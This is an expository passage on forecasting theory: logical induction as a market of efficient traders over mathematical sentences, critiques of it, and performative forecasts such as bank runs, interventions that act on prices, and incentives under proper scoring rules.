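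The bias was absent when these markets opened but appeared within a day, even when the person with the goal never traded. Other traders lowered the prices of outside events towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but did not do this for personal goals. Most of them knew little about the person beyond the goal. The person's own orders later accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the actual outcome, compared with 9% for the creator's orders in markets on outside events.

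Chen and colleagues also tried correcting the prices with a formula based on earlier markets, but the forecasts improved by only 1.5%. Lowering every price by a few points removes the average error but doesn't help anyone tell which people will succeed. That would require the information that those people had not yet traded on.

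## Logical induction: a market in mathematical sentences

The contracts discussed so far pay out according to events in the world. A contract could instead pay 1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That digit is already fixed, so there is no event to observe. Someone who hasn't computed it can still sensibly give a 7 a probability of about 10%, and can improve on that estimate only by reasoning.

Probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. Several later proposals apply the law only once somebody has proved the implication, but they don't specify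 what the probabilities should be before then.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from an old argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks these laws a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This standard is far too strict for mathematics, since the bookmaker needs to know only one theorem that the customer doesn't to guarantee a profit. The paper keeps the argument but counts only the betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could produce.

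### Proofs, prices and traders

The market runs in daily rounds, and its evidence comes from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws a sentence. For example, the list D_n for day n might contain every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

A second program sets the prices. P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a contract that pays 1 if the sentence φ is true. These prices represent the beliefs of a reasoner who tries to judge sentences before the deductive process proves or disproves them.

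The traders are also programs. Each day, a trader outputs a formula for every sentence it trades. The formula gives the number of contracts to buy at any possible prices, with a negative number meaning a sale. It can use today's prices, past prices and rational numbers, combined by addition, multiplication, maxima and a restricted kind of division. All such formulas are continuous, so a small change in prices changes the number of contracts only slightly. A trader therefore cannot buy one contract at every price below 0.5 and sell one at every other price, but it can shift gradually from buying to selling between 0.499 and 0.501.

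A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its formulas for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

### Plausible worlds and exploitation

A trader's profit depends on the value of its contracts, but the deductive process may never settle some of them. Any consistent set of axioms like Peano's leaves some sentences undecidable, meaning it neither proves nor refutes them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a market that paid only on proof would forecast whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. Contracts on an undecidable sentence and on its negation would both be worthless.

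Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value each trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world labels every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if its labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in D_n true. A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which the digit is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the deductive process publishes something that excludes it. The test for plausibility is this weak because a program has to be able to carry it out.

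Suppose a trader buys ten contracts on φ at 0.2 and ten on ψ at 0.3, paying 5 in total. Both sentences are undecidable, but one day the process outputs "φ or ψ". At least one of them is then true in every world that is still plausible, so the contracts are worth at least 10. The trader has gained at least 5, even though neither sentence has been settled.

Now take the trader's net worth, its contracts plus its cash, in every plausible world on every day. If T_i is its trade on day i and W(T) is the value of T in world W, these are the numbers

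W(T_1 + … + T_n), for every n and every W that is plausible on day n.

The trader exploits the market if these numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one contract a day. If the process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader never has more than 5 at risk, and its profit then grows by 0.5 a day without limit.

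A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Any program that produces such prices is a logical inductor.

The criterion is strict because a trader needs only possible gains to exploit the market. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence converged to 0. A trader could buy one contract when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending a total of less than 1. The value of its holdings would grow without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true, and those worlds stay plausible forever. The trader would therefore exploit the market by definition, even though it would never collect anything. So the price of an undecidable sentence cannot converge to 0, and a similar argument shows that it cannot converge to 1.

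### One trader made of all the others

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any deductive process, some program satisfies the criterion. Their algorithm simulates every efficient trader and sets prices at which these traders can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm first needs a list of the efficient traders. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each day, it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows for that day, and treats the program as placing no order if it hasn't finished. Every efficient trader appears in this list.

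Next, the algorithm limits what each trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of 10 and has already lost 4 in some plausible world, leaving 6. If today's order could lose 12 in that world, the algorithm halves the order. In general, it multiplies the order by the smallest such fraction over all plausible worlds, and it permanently stops a trader once its original orders would have used up the budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a large enough budget leaves all its orders unchanged.

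Nobody knows in advance which budget is large enough, so the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so that the weights add up to 1, and combines the weighted orders into a single trader. Since a copy with budget b can lose at most b, the combined trader can lose at most Σ b/2^(k+b) = 2.

If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Suppose the third trader on the list, with a budget of 5, is 1,000,000 ahead in some plausible world. Its weight is 1/256, so it contributes about 3,906 to the combined trader, and all the other copies together can reduce this by at most 2. If the third trader's gains are unlimited, the combined trader's are too. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market.

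### Finding the day's prices

Suppose the combined trader is made up of two traders who each place an order for the same sentence. At a price of p, the first orders 0.8 − p contracts and the second orders 2(0.3 − p). Their total order is 1.4 − 3p, which is zero when p is about 0.467. At that price the first trader buys a third of a contract and the second sells a third, so the combined trader holds nothing and cannot gain. The price is again a weighted mean, this time of 0.8 and 0.3, and the second trader counts double because its order changes twice as much with the price.

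If the market has only one sentence, and the total order is positive at a price of 0 and negative at 1, the intermediate value theorem guarantees a price in between at which the total is zero. If the total is positive at 1, the algorithm sets the price at 1, since nobody can profit from buying a contract for the most it can pay. Likewise, if the total is negative at 0, it sets the price at 0, since nobody can profit from selling at that price.

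With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another. Suppose sentence A costs p and sentence B costs q. The order for A is q − p and the order for B is 1 − p − q. Both are zero at p = q = 0.5. But if the algorithm balanced one sentence at a time, starting with q = 0.2, it would set p to 0.2, q to 0.8, p to 0.8, and q back to 0.2, then repeat these steps forever.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices works for all the sentences at once. The proof uses a rule that adds the quantity ordered of each sentence (negative for a sale) to its price, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. This rule is continuous and turns every set of prices between 0 and 1 into another such set, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, each order is either zero, a purchase at a price of 1, or a sale at a price of 0. Adding quantities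 to prices makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but the fixed point has the required property.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give the location of the fixed point, and the prices there may be irrational. The algorithm therefore goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) in any world. Continuity ensures that some list close enough to the fixed point meets this bound. For each list, only finitely many cases need checking, because the order involves only finitely many sentences.

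In the one-sentence example, a price of 0.47 leaves a total order of −0.01, a sale that gains 0.0047 if the sentence is false. This gain is below the day 7 limit of 1/128, or about 0.0078, but above the day 8 limit of about 0.0039, so on day 8 the algorithm has to look for a better price.

The daily limits 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The combined trader therefore never gains more than 1 in any world, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

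### Why the prices converge

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, without using the details of the algorithm. The usual proof supposes that a property fails and describes a trader that would profit. The simplest example is convergence: the limit

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ)

exists for every sentence φ.

If a price never settles, it falls below some number and rises above some higher number infinitely often. Suppose these numbers are 0.4 and 0.6. A trader that buys one contract below 0.4 and sells it above 0.6 gains at least 0.2 each time, but the rules don't allow this trader because its orders jump at those prices.

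The trader can get around this by buying and selling gradually. At prices of 0.4 or less, it buys enough to bring its holding to one contract. Between 0.4 and 0.45, it buys a steadily shrinking fraction of that amount, and above 0.45 it buys nothing. It starts selling at 0.55, sells a growing fraction of its holding as the price rises, and sells everything at 0.6 or more.

This trader buys each contract for at most 0.45 and sells it for at least 0.55. Its net worth never falls below −0.45, even in worlds where φ is false. Each full swing of the price earns it at least 0.10, so infinitely many swings would give it unlimited gains. The criterion rules out such exploitation, so the price must converge.

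The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a limiting price of 1, and sentences that can be disproved from the axioms have a limiting price of 0. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). P_∞ is therefore a probability distribution over the logically consistent worlds.

The limiting price of an undecidable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, by the earlier argument about the trader with shrinking purchases. The limit is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. This lower bound is higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones.

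Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, as Hanson did with his two assets, also gives a conditional probability. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these ratios, capped at 1, form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. The cap is necessary because early prices can violate the logic of "and". For example, "φ and ψ" might cost 0.12 while ψ costs 0.01, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%.

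### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

A program could easily achieve correct limits for theorems by pricing every sentence at 0 until the deductive process proves it, then raising the price to 1. Logical inductors do better because they use patterns among sentences not yet proved.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each φ_n is provable by running the program, which may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

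P_n(φ_n) → 1

for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are.

If this failed, φ_n would cost less than, say, 0.9 on day n for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one contract below 0.9, wait until the deductive process proves the sentence, and then buy the next one available below 0.9. It would gain at least 0.1 each time and never have more than 0.9 at risk, so its profits would grow without limit. As before, an actual proof has to smooth out the jump in the trader's orders.

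The market's prices also come to reflect how sentences are related. In the example, exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each n. The sum of their prices on day n converges to 1, even while the individual prices don't indicate which is true. If the sum stayed away from 1, a trader could profit by arbitrage. On Polymarket, such gaps can last because an arbitrageur's money could earn interest elsewhere. The programs that trade in a logical inductor have nowhere else to put their money, and any finite delay before a trade pays off is acceptable.

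Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that an efficient program could find. For example, the nth sentence might be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If no efficient rule, even one that uses market prices, can pick out an infinite subset of these sentences in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0.1 as n grows. Once the deductive process determines the digit, the price of that sentence moves to 0 or 1. Mathematicians expect the digits of π to be unpredictable in this sense but have not proved it.

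### Calibration

Suppose each sentence in a sequence φ_1, φ_2, … is decidable, and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. Choose a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each sentence, using an efficient rule that may depend continuously on prices, and let the weights have an infinite sum. The market's average error on the chosen sentences up to day n is

Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. For example, if only sentences priced near 0.8 get weight, and the fraction of them that are true converges, then that fraction converges to about 80%.

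The proviso is necessary because prices can look badly calibrated even when no efficient method could improve on them. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether a different remote digit of π is even. The right price for each sentence is 0.5. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the block of 10,000 is then false, at least 90% of the first 11,111 are false. Prices of 0.5 would therefore look badly calibrated most of the time.

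The average error does converge to 0 if traders can learn whether each chosen sentence is true before the next one comes up. The theorem covers every selection rule of the permitted kind, so it is much stronger than the ordinary calibration that researchers test on live markets. Unlike the regret bound for Kelly bettors, it doesn't bound the error after any finite number of forecasts.

### Trust in later prices

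A market's prices can include forecasts of its own future prices, because a sentence can describe what the pricing program will output on a later day. Let f(n) be a day after n, and let E_n stand for an expected value calculated from the prices on day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)] → 0.

In other words, the market's current prices come to match its expectations of its later prices. Suppose φ_n costs 0.4 today, and the market's expectation of its price on day f(n) is 0.6. A trader can buy the contract for 0.4 and sell for 0.6 a bundle of contracts that will be worth whatever φ_n costs on day f(n). On that day, the trader sells the contract for exactly what it owes on the bundle and keeps the 0.2 difference.

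A related theorem shows, roughly, that if the market were given the information that its later price for φ would be above 0.95, its price today would be at least 0.95. A logical inductor thus treats its later prices as better informed than its present ones.

Prices also come to reflect limited confidence in the consistency of the axioms behind the market's deductive process. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the day-n price of "no proof shorter than f(n) characters leads to a contradiction" converges to 1 for any computable function f, however fast it grows. Gödel proved that the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, so its price stays strictly between 0 and 1.

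### A sentence about its own price

Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". Such sentences can be written in arithmetic using a standard method due to Gödel. The contract on χ_n is worth 1 if the price is below 0.5, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. No price is therefore correct, just as no forecast was correct for the board whose decision changed abruptly at a forecast of 0.5.

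Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price for χ_n on day n converges to 0.5. If the threshold in the sentence is instead some p strictly between 0 and 1, the price converges to p.

Suppose the traders' total order for the sentence is 1000(0.5 − p), so the price is 0.5 and the sentence is false. If this happened every day, a trader might sell one contract a day to profit from it. The sale would change the total order to 1000(0.5 − p) − 1, which balances at a price of 0.499, so the sentence would be true and the seller would lose 0.501. If sentences of this kind were regularly true, buyers would push the price back up. The price ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

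By the calibration theorem, the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 50%. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps returning to about 80%, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling at 0.8. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can look up that day's price and see whether the sentence was true, so the sentence's price then moves to 0 or 1.

This result depends on the ban on sudden jumps in orders. A trader that could react to the exact price would buy at 0.499, sell at 0.500 and win every time, and no price would balance its orders. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the ban as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. The restriction seems reasonable, but it means the theorem avoids the paradox by limiting the traders rather than by finding a correct price.

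Such sentences also explain why the theorem about trust needed the word "roughly". Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on a certain later day will be below 0.5". If that price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so today's probability for φ given such a price should be close to 0. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p. This change hardly affects ordinary sentences, and the market can still predict that it will be wrong about paradoxical ones.

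### Does every logical inductor amount to a market?

The algorithm shows that a market of all efficient traders can produce a logical inductor. Wentworth's forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues for the converse, that for any prices that satisfy the criterion, some market of traders produces exactly those prices.

We can start with one trader, T, and a sequence of prices that T cannot exploit, then add a second trader, M, that always makes the opposite trades at those prices. If T buys three contracts, M sells three. Their orders balance every day, so the given prices are the market's prices.

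This argument requires M to have a limited budget, because if M could keep trading whatever happened, the argument would work for any prices. M loses whatever T gains, so if T could exploit the prices, M would eventually go broke. If T cannot exploit them, T's gains never exceed some limit, and M can balance T's orders forever with a budget above that limit. When there are many traders, M does the opposite of their combined order.

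The post says that this also works for infinitely many traders, as long as their budgets have a finite total. That condition seems too weak. Finite budgets limit the traders' losses, but M's solvency depends on their gains. Suppose trader k can gain up to 4^k and has a weight of 1/2^k. The weighted limits are then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum is infinite, so no finite budget is sure to keep M solvent.

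Choosing smaller weights to suit the prices can repair the argument. With a weight of 1/8^k for trader k, the weighted limits in this example add up to 1. Since every efficient trader's gains have some limit, suitable weights always exist. But the traders' shares of the market then depend on the prices that the market is supposed to explain, and may be impossible to compute.

A reader commenting below the post raises a different objection. In the original algorithm, the combined trader faces a program that sets prices, not an opposing trader like M. The reader suggests that this matters little, because the opposite of any efficient trader is also efficient and so is already on the list.

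Wentworth compares his result with theorems showing that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The comparison is fair, but we can learn little from such results about the underlying mechanism. A logical inductor need not contain anything that resembles a trader, and M can be a very strange participant, since the only requirement on it is that the sums come out right.

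### How far the guarantees reach

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. Suppose the combined trader's order on some day involves 50 sentences. Even if prices could only be multiples of 0.01, there would be more than 10^100 lists of prices to search, and checking one list directly would mean looking at up to 2^50, or about 10^15, ways of assigning true or false to the sentences.

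The other main limitation is that the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day, and a faster algorithm would not change that. If we set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains from finitely many mistakes. Results such as "P_n(φ_n) converges to 1" do not give a day by which the price must be close to 1.

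The trader that profits from underpriced theorems shows how long learning might take. Suppose the proof of φ_n arrives on day 2^n. The trader waits for each purchase to settle before making the next, so its first five purchases fall on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth doesn't settle until day 2^65,536. A cleverer trader could correct the prices sooner by spreading its budget over several bets at once, but the theorem doesn't establish how much sooner.

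The construction gives a numerical bound. The combined trader is never more than 1 ahead, and its losing members cost it at most 2, so a trader with number k and budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) from the prices. As with Kelly bettors, the limit on a trader's gains depends on how little of the money it started with. But under this bound the thousandth program on the list, with a budget of 10, could still gain more than 10^304, and a program that does anything interesting will probably come much later.

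The guarantees also depend on the class of traders. The market is not guaranteed to learn a pattern that takes more than polynomial time to recognise. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a smaller class, such as traders that run in time proportional to n², would give a faster inductor that misses more patterns.

The algorithm's price for "for every x, ψ(x)" need not converge to 1, even if every case is true. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can guarantee this convergence while also keeping the probabilities of undecidable sentences away from 0 and 1 and satisfying a weak form of coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the first property to keep the other two.

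Finally, the algorithm cannot focus on the sentences that matter for a decision, which makes it less useful to an agent that has to act.

### Bets that nobody can settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction depends on a formal theory chosen in advance. The market's prices come to reflect what the axioms imply, but they don't show why anyone should trust those axioms. They would prefer an account in which a formal theory becomes trusted because trading on it is profitable.

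They also complain that logical induction gives no information about how a sentence P(x) is related to "there is an x such that P(x)". This seems overstated, because if the axioms include those of first-order logic, the limiting price of "some x has property P" is at least as high as the limiting price of "3 has property P". The market does not guarantee that checking every case will settle the general statement, and Sawin and Demski's theorem limits what any computable method could do about that.

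The alternative starts from two easy kinds of contract. The claim "Bob will die" is verifiable, meaning that people will eventually know if it is true, so a contract on it can pay 1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, because people will eventually know if it is false. A contract on that claim can pay 1 immediately, provided the holder returns the money if Bob dies.

A sentence such as "there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y)" may be neither. Checking larger and larger finite ranges doesn't help. For example, if P(x, y) means that x is at least as large as y, the sentence says that there is a largest number. The sentence is false, but it is true within every range from 1 to t, because t is the largest number there. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for a class of more complicated sentences, no computable rule can assign each contract a daily value that always converges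 to 1 if its sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.

One proposal uses contracts that work like options. The holder of a contract on "there is an x such that P(x)" may choose any finite list of numbers and exchange the contract for one on "P(x) holds for some x on the list". With a contract on "for every x, P(x)", the opponent chooses the list, and the holder must accept a contract on "P(x) holds for every x on the list" in exchange. The exchanges continue until the contract is on a statement that a computer can check.

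In the example, the holder might list the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The opponent then chooses y = 1,001, which is larger than every number on the list, so the contract pays nothing. The opponent can beat any list the holder chooses, so a well-informed trader would not pay for the contract.

The price now measures what traders would pay to play this game, which can be less than their probability that the sentence is true. A trader may be certain that some x has the required property but have no idea how large it is, so any finite list she picks might miss it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that a claim of existence requires a way of finding an example. The prices of their contracts therefore measure something somewhat different from the probability of truth that logical induction tries to estimate.

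### Leaving the choice of logic open

Logical induction also assumes ordinary logic. Every plausible world makes exactly one of φ and "not φ" true, so a contract on each is always worth 1 in total, and traders force the two prices to add up to about 1. These prices give no independent reason to accept that exactly one of the sentences is true, because that rule is part of how the market values contracts.

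One could instead start with goods that cost between 0 and 1, assume nothing about what they mean, and look for trades that can never lose money. These trades play the role of implication. For instance, anyone should be willing to exchange a contract on "rain and clouds" for one on "rain", since the second pays whenever the first does.

Selling a contract short corresponds to negation. The seller sets aside 1 as security and owes the contract's value, v, so the position is worth 1 − v. This is the rule for "not" in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A market could also follow intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that either a sentence or its negation must be true. The prices of φ and "not φ" then need not add up to 1, but their prices conditional on "φ or not φ" do.

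## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a price has no effect on the event it forecasts. This assumption fails if news of a bank's likely collapse makes customers withdraw their money, or if an election forecast persuades people to stay at home. As before, f(p) is the event's probability once the forecast p is public, so a correct forecast is a fixed point, p = f(p).

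Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

### When a correct public forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which nobody reacts to, from public ones, and formally analyzed when a public forecast can come true despite people's reactions to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which can lead some voters to support the predicted winner and others the underdog. Simon had learned of the problem from Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

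Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a published share of p changes this to 0.52 − 0.3(p − 0.5), because some voters support whoever is behind. A pollster who publishes 52% will see a result of 51.4%. If she allows for the reaction and publishes 51.5%, the result is 51.5%.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed to assume only that f is continuous, because Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point. Real electorates are finite, so the true f moves in small steps and may have no fixed point, but with a million voters the forecast would miss by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

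Continuity may also fail for other reasons, which is a more serious difficulty. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. Even where a correct forecast exists, the theorem doesn't help anyone find it, and the pollster above had to know how voters would react.

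### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

A newspaper publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give this example with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if published. The bank is fairly safe if the forecast is 0.1 and very likely to fail if it is 0.9, but checking forecasts against outcomes would not reveal a problem in either case.

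The newspaper may reach a different fixed point depending on where it starts. If it publishes 0.5, the probability becomes 0.476, and repeated updates lower the forecast towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the next forecast is 0.718, and later ones rise towards 0.9. A forecast at the middle fixed point is correct, but the point is unstable because any small error grows. At a stable fixed point, the curve of f crosses the diagonal from above to below.

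Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem about such updating from *performative prediction*, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions that influence outcomes. The theorem covers repeatedly retraining a model on the data that its last version produced. Retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain smoothness and convexity conditions. For one probability and the quadratic penalty, it is enough that the slope of f is never steeper than some fixed number below 1. Each update then multiplies the error by at most that number. The bank-run function has a slope of about 1.2 at 0.6, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

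### Boards and regulators that act on the price

Suppose a struggling project succeeds with probability 0.7 if the board intervenes and 0.4 if it doesn't. The board intervenes exactly when the price of the success contract is below 0.5. As with the earlier board that replaced its chief executive at a sharp threshold, no price is correct, because any price below 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.7 and any other price leads to 0.4.

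If the board funded only promising projects, with the same two probabilities, both 0.7 and 0.4 would be correct prices, because the board would provide the money at 0.7 and withhold it at 0.4. A sharp threshold can therefore leave the market with no correct price or more than one, depending on whether the board acts when the price is above or below it.

The intervening board can again restore a correct price by randomising. Suppose its chance of intervening falls linearly from 1 at a price of 0.45 to 0 at 0.55. Between those prices, f(p) = 0.4 + 3(0.55 − p), and the only fixed point is 0.5125. At that price the board intervenes with probability 0.375, and 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.5125.

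The board's reaction also makes it harder for the board to learn about a project from its price. Let s be the probability of success without intervention, which the traders know and the board doesn't, and suppose that intervening adds 0.3. Under the gradual policy, a project with s = 0.3 has a price of 0.4875 and one with s = 0.4 has a price of 0.5125, so a difference of 0.1 in s changes the price by only 0.025. The more narrowly the board concentrates its reaction around 0.5, the closer the prices of all projects with s between 0.2 and 0.5 get to 0.5.

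*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) identifies a similar difficulty for central banks. Under one proposal, a central bank would adjust its policy until private forecasts of inflation equalled its target. If that always worked, the forecasts would stay at the target whatever happened in the economy, and the bank could no longer learn from them which adjustment to make. Bernanke and Woodford showed that strict targeting of this kind typically rules out a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are correct given the policy that follows from them. Looser policies based on forecasts are particularly prone to several equilibria. They concluded that a central bank can use private forecasts but ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

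Boards and bank supervisors face the same trouble with share and bond prices. Goldstein (2008) notes the widespread belief that a low valuation prompts boards to replace chief executives. If traders expect the replacement to help, the share price already includes some of the benefit, so it doesn't look as low. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010) analyse this feedback. Most models of financial markets exclude it by assuming that a security's value doesn't depend on its price. They show that prices can become less revealing when people act on them, and that the board's own information and the market's complement each other.

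The project example shows how the price and the board's own information can complement each other. A price of 0.7 could mean that s = 0.7 and the board will do nothing, or that s = 0.4 and it will intervene. Suppose the board's accountants can estimate s to within 0.1. They can't reliably tell 0.45 from 0.55, so the board can't always decide whether to intervene from their estimate alone, but they can easily tell 0.4 from 0.7. If s is 0.45, the price is 0.75, and the accountants can rule out s = 0.75. If s is 0.55, the price is 0.55, and they can rule out s = 0.25 with an intervention. In both cases, the board learns the exact value of s by combining the price with the accountants' estimate.

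Acting on prices may also discourage the trading that makes them informative. In the model of *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014), risk-averse speculators trade more boldly when a government uses its own information to correct problems, because this reduces the uncertainty they face. If the government relies more on the market price, speculators face more uncertainty and trade less on what they know.

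Some policies based on prices are not self-defeating. *Market-Based Mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi, 2021) shows in general which combinations of states, prices and actions a decision-maker can bring about, including when she worries about manipulation or multiple equilibria. Both worries apply to the board. Under its gradual policy, a trader who raises the price by 0.02 reduces the chance of intervention by 20 percentage points.

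### Forecasting at random

If the board keeps its sharp threshold, a forecaster can randomise instead. She announces 0.499 a third of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The board intervenes after the first announcement but not the second, so the project succeeds 0.7/3 + 2 × 0.4/3 = 50% of the time, almost exactly her average forecast.

Perdomo proved a general version of this by turning the results of an online algorithm into a single randomised forecaster. The algorithm must keep its forecasts calibrated against any sequence of outcomes. For the resulting forecaster, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every test c in a chosen class, where x describes the case, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. With good algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The result holds however many jumps the function f has, and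 building the forecaster doesn't require knowing f.

This answers Morgenstern only if we don't distinguish sharply between nearly equal forecasts. In the board's case, success follows 70% of the announcements of 0.499. A test that treated 0.499 and 0.5 quite differently, as the board itself does, would expose the error. Similarly, a trader who saw exact prices could exploit a logical inductor on sentences about its own price.

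Correct forecasts can also be useless. Suppose people believe forecasts so completely that f(p) = p. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, but her expected quadratic penalty is 0.25, the highest that any constant forecast can produce here. Announcing 0 would also be correct, with no penalty. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass every bounded test in this way and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

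He concludes from this that we should rethink what we want from forecasts. That seems right, but predictability alone is a poor substitute for accuracy. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected penalty of 0.09, but the bank's customers would care which one was issued.

### A scored forecaster prefers to be wrong

Suppose that a single forecaster is scored by a proper scoring rule and knows how people will react. If she forecasts p, the event happens with probability f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), so her forecast has a modest effect and the only fixed point is 0.7. Her expected quadratic penalty is f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))². The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the square of her error.

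| Report | Resulting probability | Expected quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.2240 |
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.2100 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.2073 |
| 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.2080 |
| 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.2180 |

Her best report is 0.767, which produces a probability of 0.713, even though a report of 0.7 would have been exactly right. Overstating the probability makes the event slightly more likely and so easier to predict, and for small overstatements this gain outweighs the penalty for the error.

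Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting the world as it is, from steering, which is moving the world somewhere more predictable. In terms of learning, moving the report from 0.7 to 0.767 would raise the penalty by 0.0044 if the probability stayed at 0.7. But the report also steers the probability from 0.7 to 0.713, which lowers the penalty by 0.0071, for a net reduction of 0.0027.

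This corresponds to their distinction between two kinds of solution. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better given the probability it produces. Under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is a fixed point. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better when we count each forecast's effect on the outcome. In the example, 0.7 is stable and 0.767 is optimal.

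Steering can do more damage when there are several fixed points. For the bank-run function, the best report under the quadratic rule is 1, so the newspaper's forecaster would announce that a run is certain. The probability of a run would then become 0.946, and her expected penalty would be 0.054 instead of the 0.09 she could get by reporting honestly.

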